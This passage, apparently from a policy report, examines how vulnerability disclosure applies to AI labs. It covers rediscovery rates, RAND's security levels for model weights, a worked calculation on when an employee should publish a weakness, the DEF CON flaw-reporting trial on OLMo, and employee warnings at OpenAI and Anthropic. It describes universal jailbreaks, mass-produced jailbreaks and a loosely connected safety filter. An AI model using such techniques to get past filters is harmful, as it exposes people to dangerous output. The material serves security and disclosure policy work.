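| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most duplicates arrived quickly. For Chrome, the duplicate rate was 6.9% one month after the first report and 9.5% after three months. For Android, it was 13.9% after one month and 20.2% after three. The low figure for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, may partly reflect poor records. Two groups found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

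These rates probably understate rediscovery. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the count mostly stops there, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. Other behavior inflates the rates. Some finders follow well-known researchers to software that looks promising, so their discoveries aren't fully independent, and some submit one flaw under several names to collect more bounties. Herr and colleagues corrected their first version after discovering that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

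That first version, which Herr and colleagues published in July 2017, also combined the rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency holds. It suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in attacks each year might be ones that the government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. The October revision dropped this calculation because nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from those in public databases.

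*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reports a much lower figure. The RAND team obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers, codenamed BUSBY in the study. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and each used a flaw that had no public patch when the group found it. The team then checked which flaws had since become public. The median share that others had found and disclosed was 5.76% over intervals of a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Treating all 14 years as one interval gave 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

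Part of the large gap at three months, under 1% against 9.5% or 20.2%, comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. Bug databases contain whatever people report, including flaws that several people can find with the same automatic tools. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws they could turn into working attacks, and they may have looked in places and used methods that bounty hunters didn't. Both estimates could be right for their own samples if several people find each easy flaw but only one finds each hard flaw.

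The two teams also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the vendor, even if the public never heard about either report, while Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only when it became public. If a rival intelligence service had found half of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the RAND figure would be the same. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that how often flaws become public isn't quite the question that most concerns critics of government secrecy. The RAND sample was also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 exploits, and outsiders can't check them because the data are secret.

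People can also draw opposite conclusions from a low rediscovery rate. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017), the slides for a joint talk by the two teams, points out that flaws may be hard to find or may be very common. If they are common, repairing one protects users only modestly, because an attacker can look for another. But any chance that an enemy will find a dangerous flaw may be more than a government should accept.

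Both datasets end before AI models became useful for finding flaws, so the rates are probably too low for software today. Herr and colleagues observed that when a testing tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it. The same presumably applies when thousands of people can search the same code with the same AI model. Hacktron's success with a newer version of Claude suggests that a new release can make a flaw discoverable by many people at once. But AI may also help vendors find and fix the easy flaws first, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

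For an insider's warning, though, it may be better to count the employees who could notice the weakness than the outsiders who could find it. Outsiders can't download a lab's staff permissions and test them. But if 800 employees can copy the weights, all 800 are in a position to notice that, and a spy needs to recruit only one. The secret may therefore be poorly kept even if bounty hunters are unlikely to discover it.

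### Attacks after publication

The other input is how much more often people attack a flaw once it is public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks lasted an average of 312 days, and after disclosure the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

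This supports Schneier's graph of rising danger. It doesn't show that publication was a mistake in those 18 cases, since attackers were already using the flaws and disclosure let defenders respond. The largest increase is also a poor estimate of a typical one.

Attackers need some time to turn a description into an attack. In the RAND data, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and 71% of exploits took a month or less. Those developers were skilled, but AI models may now make up for a lack of skill. A vendor that needs two months to release a patch can't count on finishing before attackers have a working exploit.

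For a lab's model weights, the number of attacks matters less than whether any succeeds. The Code Red worm spread across a huge number of servers, and each server repaired reduced the damage. But a lab may store its best model in only a few places. Publishing a weakness might attract only two additional capable attackers, and one of them could steal the weights.

### Whether software is a special case

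AI researchers borrowed the disclosure rules of computer security before anyone asked whether they suited AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics drew on the same tradition. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study defences. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing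 them, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often make sense for software. Engineers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can download it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. If any of these conditions fails, publication becomes harder to defend.

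Shevlane and Dafoe give examples from other fields of problems that are hard to fix. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus does little for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He said the only simple and fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would mean giving up something useful. Fake text is similarly hard to defend against, because nobody can send readers an update that makes them immune to it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI research than in computer security. They don't recommend secrecy in general, because their framework leaves out the other benefits of publishing science.

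Shevlane and Dafoe's framework breaks down Swire's two effects, the help disclosure gives attackers and the help it gives defenders. Publication helps attackers who can understand and use the knowledge but wouldn't otherwise have obtained it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than justify publishing on the grounds that someone else soon will.

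They were writing about research, and a security weakness in a lab differs from a new algorithm, but some of their conditions favour disclosure here. A lab can impose a repair centrally, as a website can, so by their conditions OpenAI's login flaw looks much like an ordinary software flaw. Excessive access to model weights looks more like the master key, since removing that access makes everyday work harder. Publication also can't alert managers who already know about the weakness and have chosen to leave it unfixed, though it may change the consequences they face for that choice.

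### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only illustrate how theft risk and repair time combine. Suppose a lab's model weights are badly protected, and there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals them while the weakness is secret. If the weakness stays secret, the lab will repair it in 18 months. An employee has reported it privately and could publish the details at the end of month 3. Publication would raise the risk of theft to 6% a month until the repair. The lab might then finish the repair by the end of month 5, or it might keep to its original schedule.

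A 2% monthly risk of theft leaves a 98% chance of getting through a month without one. Multiplying the monthly chances gives the chance of getting through several months without a theft, and subtracting that from 100% gives the total risk. The last two rows of the table assume that the notice omits the details and so raises the risk only to 2.5% a month.

| What happens | Chance of no theft | Total risk |
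|---|---|---|
| Silence, repair at month 18 | 0.98¹⁸ = 0.695 | 30.5% |
| Details published, repair at month 5 | 0.98³ × 0.94² = 0.832 | 16.8% |
| Details published, repair at month 18 | 0.98³ × 0.94¹⁵ = 0.372 | 62.8% |
| Details omitted, repair at month 5 | 0.98³ × 0.975² = 0.895 | 10.5% |
| Details omitted, repair at month 18 | 0.98³ × 0.975¹⁵ = 0.644 | 35.6% |

Publishing the details nearly halves the risk if the lab hurries and more than doubles it if the lab doesn't. The decision therefore depends on p, the chance that publication makes the lab hurry. The average risk after publication is 16.8p + 62.8(1 − p), in per cent, and publication pays only if this is below 30.5:

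62.8 − 46.0p < 30.5, so p > 32.3 / 46.0, or about 70%.

For the notice without details, the same calculation gives

35.6 − 25.1p < 30.5, so p > 5.1 / 25.1, or about 20%.

An employee would need to be fairly sure the lab would hurry before publishing everything, but a modest chance of that would justify the notice. The notice may put less pressure on the lab, which can dismiss a vague claim, but the difference would have to be large to matter. If the notice has a 40% chance of making the lab hurry, it leaves an average risk of 25.6%. Publishing the full details would need about an 81% chance of making the lab hurry to leave a lower risk.

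The results are sensitive to the monthly risk while the weakness is secret, which depends on how likely attackers are to rediscover it. If they are already close to finding it and that risk is 5% a month, silence leads to a total risk of 60.3%, and publishing the details lowers the total if the chance that the lab hurries exceeds about 14%. At 0.5% a month, the total risk from silence is only 8.6%, and publishing the details would raise it to 13.0% even if the lab were certain to hurry. RAND's yearly rediscovery figure works out at about 0.5% a month, and the three-month figure for Android at about 7%. Neither measures theft, but the range is wide enough that the available evidence does little to settle whether publishing is better.

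The example understates the case for deadlines because it assumes that the lab does nothing until the employee publishes. A lab that believes the threat may fix the weakness by month 3, in which case nobody publishes and the total risk is 5.9%. So it can make sense to announce a deadline even when publishing once it expires would do harm. Researchers have measured whether software vendors work faster under deadlines. But if the lab has ignored the warning by month 3, the employee has reason to be more pessimistic about p when deciding whether to publish.

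The example leaves out several other complications. Each month's risk stays the same until somebody publishes or the lab finishes the repair, but a real lab could add a stopgap such as an extra alarm, and attackers might need weeks to use the details. A theft in month 4 counts the same as one in month 17, although the model may be close to obsolete by the later date. The employee knows all the numbers, including the 18 months, and is right about the weakness. The example also treats one warning in isolation, but a lab that learns from it that employees do publish may repair the next weakness sooner, or may stop telling its employees about weaknesses.

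The calculation can be quite different for a skipped safety test. Suppose the danger is an accident caused by the model itself, again with a 2% chance each month, and publication doesn't make an accident more likely. The total risk falls from 30.5% to 9.6% if the lab hurries, and stays at 30.5% if it doesn't. Publishing is then worthwhile on security grounds if there is any chance the lab will hurry.

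## Proving a weakness and agreeing that it is fixed

The worked example assumed that the employee was right about the weakness and that everyone would agree that it had been fixed. Finders and software vendors often disagree about both, but they have fairly good ways of settling these disagreements.

### How finders and vendors settle a software report

A finder's best evidence is a demonstration that someone else can repeat. The finder sends the vendor the steps, the software version and often a short program that triggers the flaw, and the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw on their own machines. OpenAI could likewise see Hacktron's proposed code change for itself.

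Many flaws then get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by the non-profit MITRE, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that MITRE lets other organisations issue numbers within their own area and handles disputes itself. For example, a report about Apache's software goes first to the Apache Software Foundation, and MITRE can hear an appeal.

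The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts almost 30,000 flaws in a decade that scored 9 or more, which makes them "critical". The basic score adds a figure for the damage to a figure for how easy the attack is. Suppose that anyone who logs in over the internet with an ordinary staff account can open a lab's model weights. Under version 3.1 of the rules, the damage figure is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, because the attacker can read everything but can't alter or delete it. The other figure multiplies a constant by factors for an attack over the internet, no special difficulty, an ordinary account, and no need to trick anybody:

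8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835.

The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5 under the rules, a "medium" score. An account that opened a list of customers' names would get the same score. The lab can choose to mark secrecy as especially important, which raises the score to 8.3.

The finder checks a repair by running the exploit again on the new version, preferably with a few variations, since some patches fix only part of a flaw. This is harder with online services. Cattell and colleagues point out that users can't see which version they are using, nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair, and CVE numbers for such services are rare. A finder who wants to prove later that the flaw existed needs a dated record from before the fix.

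Vendors also reject reports. "Working as intended" means that the vendor doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw. "Won't fix" means that it acknowledges the flaw but won't repair it, perhaps because the repair would cost too much. Either can be an honest answer. Bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd offer mediation or appeals, but they can't patch the vendor's product themselves, and a finder who still disagrees usually has no option except to publish the finding.

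A specific flaw in a lab's systems fits this procedure well. An employee may even be better placed than an outsider to check the repair, by reading the changed code.

### Broad access and RAND's security levels

If an employee warns that 800 employees can copy the model weights, a manager can truthfully reply that the permissions are working as intended. The employee needs a standard for what the permissions should be. The best known comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at AI companies. The study defines five security levels, each based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

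| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
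| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND thought no one could yet reach SL5. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

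These levels let an employee make a more precise claim than "the weights are badly protected". If the lab has promised SL3, the employee can say that staff can copy the files without using a restricted interface or getting approval. A list of permissions would be strong evidence of this, and both sides could agree in advance what the list should look like after the repair.

Counting people isn't enough, though. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces ease this conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. A lab might therefore fix the weakness while 800 people still have some kind of access. It might also cut the number to 60 but overlook a second, unguarded copy of the weights. It is even harder to count the people who know how to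 build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to such knowledge, which can leak in a brief conversation.

RAND warns that its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An employee can therefore defend a claim that a lab falls short of SL2 more easily than a claim that it falls short of SL4.

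Labs have said little about the level they have reached. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including protection for the weights. Anthropic's level 3 is not the same as RAND's level 3. On 14 May, Anthropic had amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its level 3 security must stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An employee who could show that a skilled colleague was able to steal the weights would therefore have had a stronger case before the amendment than after it, even if the protection of the weights had not changed.

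Anthropic's 2026 version of the policy again covers insider threats and recommends SL4 to the industry, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This recommendation is weaker than a promise to meet SL4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

Outside estimates don't settle much either. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated and probably older forum post, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but the grades cover safety in general. No independent assessor seems to have published a RAND security level for a named lab.

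An incident can sometimes prove a weakness. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The case suggests that one contractor's permissions could extend further than Anthropic intended, though reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

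### Judging a safety measure

A skipped safety test can be fairly easy to prove. If the lab promised to run the test before release, the evidence is the promise and the missing result, and the fix is to run the test. Disputes are harder to settle when the lab ran a test but the employee thinks it was too weak. Anthropic has admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities requires assessments "more subjective than we would like." Two competent people could read the same results and disagree about whether to release the model.

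Filters against misuse are easier to measure. Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field despite the filter. An employee who claimed to have one could try it on a list of such questions, and the lab could repeat the test.

Proving a smaller failure takes statistics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab says its filter misses no more than 1% of dangerous requests. An employee tries 200 and finds eight misses, when a 1% miss rate would produce about two. If the lab were right, a result this bad would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The result is strong evidence against the lab's claim, provided the employee didn't choose the requests most likely to get through. Proving the repair takes more tries. To be 95% confident that the filter now misses less than 1%, the lab needs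 299 tries without a miss, because a filter that missed 1% would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99²⁹⁹). The lab would have to repeat the test on later versions of the model, since they could bring the problem back.

People can prove a weakness and agree that it is fixed only if the lab has made a testable claim. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of what labs have published, notes that xAI reported having "filters" against chemical weapons abuse without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

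### Extending disclosure to flaws in AI models

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to deal with problems like these. The CVE programme counts something as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A biased hiring model may not meet that test. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which the vendor must set out in a document called a model card. A single mistake, such as a spam filter missing one email, usually isn't worth reporting, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is.

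The finder submits examples of the model's behaviour and argues that they violate the card. The vendor first checks that the examples are real, then decides whether they are within scope. It can reject the report on either ground, or because the examples are a biased sample. The finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may ask the vendor for data that is too sensitive to show the finder. If the panel recognises the flaw, the vendor is supposed to start work on it. The system keeps the examples and retests them from time to time, in case the flaw returns.

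*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. Volunteers helped the participants argue their case, but staff from the institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, so the trial didn't really test an independent panel.

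The judges sent most reports back at the first check, often because the reports showed only one example of a known problem. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. One security engineer found this frustrating but learned to build broader cases, and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out.

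Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Its card could be read as supporting that use, so the judges changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this will prevent harm among responsible users, which may be true, but the model itself did not change. A vendor can make a flaw stop counting as one by rewriting the standard, a difficulty that Anthropic's footnote also raises. An employee who reports a flaw should therefore record which version of the standard was in force that day.

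The trial also showed that an insider can see things a finder can't. While processing reports, the judges discovered that they had connected OLMo's filter more loosely than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants had no access to this setting, but an employee could have found it without writing a jailbreak.

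*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a broader proposal. It calls for a standard form for flaw reports, a promise of legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and a central hub that would collect reports and share them, because a flaw in one company's model may exist in others. Two of the co-authors work at the bug bounty company HackerOne and describe the proposal in a company blog post (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). HackerOne would probably gain business from the proposal, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

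The proposal is meant for outsiders, but a standard report could help an employee too. An outside researcher could repeat the employee's test on the public version of a model, so nobody would have to trust the employee or see a confidential file. This won't work if the problem is staff permissions or a skipped test, because outsiders can't observe those.

### Which reports AI companies accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines what companies invite people to report. The researchers took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, then searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for their policies. They found 168 policy documents, but only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. They split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers first sorted the same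 100 units separately and agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Group | Companies | Reported share | Policy on AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 16% | Explains which ones to report, or offers a separate channel |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accepts security reports but doesn't address AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Refuses them, or has no channel for any report |

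The percentages are of all 264 companies, not the 168 policies, and 46 companies is really about 17%. "Restrictive" is a slightly misleading label, because only seven companies explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Companies that build models did better. Only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

Companies most readily accepted reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers, accepted reports of that. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks. The reasons for refusing AI reports included that the behaviour was expected, that nobody could reproduce it reliably, and that the finder had shown no real effect on security.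 OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are unsuitable for a bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair point when the output is merely rude, but instructions for a weapon could harm other people.

Written policies don't always show what companies do in practice. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed AI flaws even though its policy didn't mention them. Companies also write these policies for outsiders who test their products, so the policies don't clearly cover a skipped safety test.

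### The employee's evidence and the independent assessor

The most convincing way to prove that an employee can copy the weights is to copy them, but that is also what a thief would do. Even a harmless attempt may break the lab's access rules, and the monitoring that RAND recommends for SL3 should set off an alarm. A list of permissions is safer evidence because it shows who could copy the files without anyone having to copy them. Asking the lab to authorise a test is better still. RAND's SL3 includes tests that imitate a malicious insider, and SL4 includes attempts to extract the weights.

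Documents pose a similar problem. The only proof that a manager rejected a repair may be a confidential email, and copying it carries legal risks of its own. Instead, the employee can note where the evidence is, such as the date of the meeting or the name of the test. The note proves nothing to the public, but it would be very useful to someone entitled to see the records. RAND also lists a register of known risks among the SL3 measures, so the weakness may already be recorded there.

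An independent assessor could be that person. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a model's "security posture" among the things an outside evaluator may assess. The assessor could read the permissions list, try with the lab's consent to extract the weights, and return three months later to repeat the test. The employee wouldn't have to take any files, and the public wouldn't have to choose between two unsupported claims, as it did with Ferguson and Intel.

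One ranking of the field's needs suggests that assessors don't yet have an agreed method. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed, and methods for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. A lab that pays for its own audit could also look for a lenient assessor, and every assessor who knows a lab's defences in detail is another person a spy could target.

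An assessor still seems the best available remedy for broad access and skipped tests, because the facts exist and the main obstacle is confidentiality. A repeatable exploit is usually enough to prove a specific flaw. When people disagree about whether a test was good enough, an assessor can establish what the lab tested and found, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, on which the assessor has no special authority.

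Much also depends on who can start the assessment. If only the lab can, a manager who has already rejected the repair can also block the assessment.

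## Who receives the private report

In software, a vendor that rejects a report can't stop the finder from taking it to someone else. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* describes coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one." For an employee of an AI lab, a manager, then an executive, then perhaps a board member are fairly obvious first answers. All of these people belong to the lab, and it is much less clear whom the employee should tell outside it.

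### What a coordinator does

A finder normally starts with the vendor's security team. CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* recommends this because vendors are often easy to contact and responsive, and suggests asking them how long a fix will take. If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists other reasons to do so: the finder may be inexperienced or overstretched, the finder and vendor may disagree, many vendors may share the flaw, or the flaw may threaten major infrastructure.

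The coordinator first checks the report. A vendor that would dismiss an unknown hacker finds it harder to dismiss an organisation that regularly handles such reports. The coordinator can also protect the finder by passing the report on without the finder's name, which helps if the vendor tends to threaten people. It also tracks the deadline for publication, as CERT/CC has done since it announced its 45-day limit in 2000, so the finder doesn't have to decide alone when to publish.

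The coordinator's remaining job is to inform everyone else who needs to know. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* includes among them "downstream vendors", companies that build the flawed component into their own products. Repairs can fail to reach those products. In Hacktron's case, a year-old repair to one component had never reached OpenAI's forum.

A coordinator can't order a vendor to fix anything. Its influence depends largely on the vendor's knowledge that it will publish eventually.

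### What happened when employees told only OpenAI

The two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring took their warning directly to top executives. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman describe their emails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, written for the New York Times. According to the full story, which DT Next carried, executives told the employees that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. In a software dispute, this would count as "won't fix". Silence is the usual trigger for calling in a coordinator, and the executives did reply, but they and the employees certainly disagreed.

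The reporters saw messages that set out the employees' concerns, so the warning almost certainly existed. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the workers themselves, who spoke anonymously. Nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Two employees also told the newspaper that workers had raised similar concerns for months, and had asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for safety issues and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster. No remarks in the story address what the executives told the two employees.

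In a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said that some OpenAI employees were raising security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees had told senior leaders and the board, and some had come away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

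One complaint was about OpenAI's main code repository. Anyone with access to it could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools, and the company didn't always check the changes.

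OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, which is compatible with the complaint because it may not have done so before. Elana Widmann, another spokesperson, said OpenAI was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

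One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's report had come the month before. The timing suggests that they did more than years of complaints to make the company act, although Sottiaux may have used the complaints to decide where to start.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

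The best-known warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and stole details about the design of its technology. According to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

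Reuters reports that Aschenbrenner wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach, he shared it with some board members. In software terms, he reported to people above the vendor's security team but still within the vendor.

OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, and he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. According to his account in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), OpenAI fired him after he raised his security concerns with the board. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his descriptions of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board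 about it before he joined.

The public evidence doesn't settle why he lost his job. A company can have a genuine complaint about a leak and still treat the employee more harshly because of an unwelcome memo.

If the directors already knew about the breach, as Bourgeois said, Aschenbrenner's memo gave them mainly his opinion that the defences were still too weak. Directors can't easily check such an opinion, and the people they would naturally ask were the executives he was criticising. A coordinator with technical staff could have told the board whether his concern was justified. It could also have withheld his name, though colleagues might have recognised the argument anyway.

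### The comparison with Hacktron

OpenAI fixed the login flaw about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, while employees say they complained for years about other weaknesses. Fixing the login flaw slowed nobody down, whereas splitting up a shared repository or adding monitoring to every test interferes with research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." The faster response to Hacktron therefore doesn't show that labs listen to outsiders and ignore their own staff.

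Patrick Wardle's stalled report is a better comparison, because he was also an outsider reporting a specific flaw. Both he and Hacktron contacted friends at OpenAI, so knowing the right person may matter more than being an outsider. OpenAI eventually fixed the flaw Wardle reported and paid his group $500.

Journalists also hear mainly about warnings that failed, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem has no reason to call a reporter. If a lab receives 200 warnings in a year and newspapers report five that it ignored, readers can't tell from those stories whether the lab acted on all of the other 195 or none of them.

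### The labs' own reporting policies

OpenAI has a formal channel for employees whose concerns aren't resolved in ordinary discussion. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, encourages them to raise "AI safety concerns" in the normal course of work, but lets them go to the Compliance team or an anonymous Integrity Line at any time. The policy's examples include weaknesses in monitoring, so the two employees' warning would have qualified. The New York Times story doesn't mention whether they used either route.

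The next step depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. It investigates misconduct, roughly a breach of law or company policy. Staff aim to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days. They check for conflicts of interest, gather documents and interview the people involved. If the report raises a safety concern, OpenAI instead conducts a review, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". The policy sets no deadline for this review.

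Compliance reviews whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a business decision and that the appropriate people have been involved.

This is a sensible test for a warning that never reached the person in charge. It works less well when executives have heard the warning and decided to go ahead. Compliance could find that the right people had made an informed decision, and the monitoring would not change.

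An employee might do better to report misconduct than a safety concern. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so someone who can show that a manager knowingly broke a written rule has a claim to a proper investigation. But OpenAI also lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as a safety concern, so an employee who reports a skipped test can't be sure which procedure the company will use.

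The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI labs, reviewed the policy two weeks later. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab and finds that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement was giving Compliance the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that under the earlier version, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

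AIWI still found no right of appeal and no way for an employee to go directly to the board's safety committee. It couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from executives. It praised the new time limits without mentioning that OpenAI states them only for misconduct.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected failures to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about him go to Anthropic's president. An employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak can't report that through this channel. When Anthropic narrows a commitment, as it did with theft by insiders in May 2025, it also narrows what employees can report.

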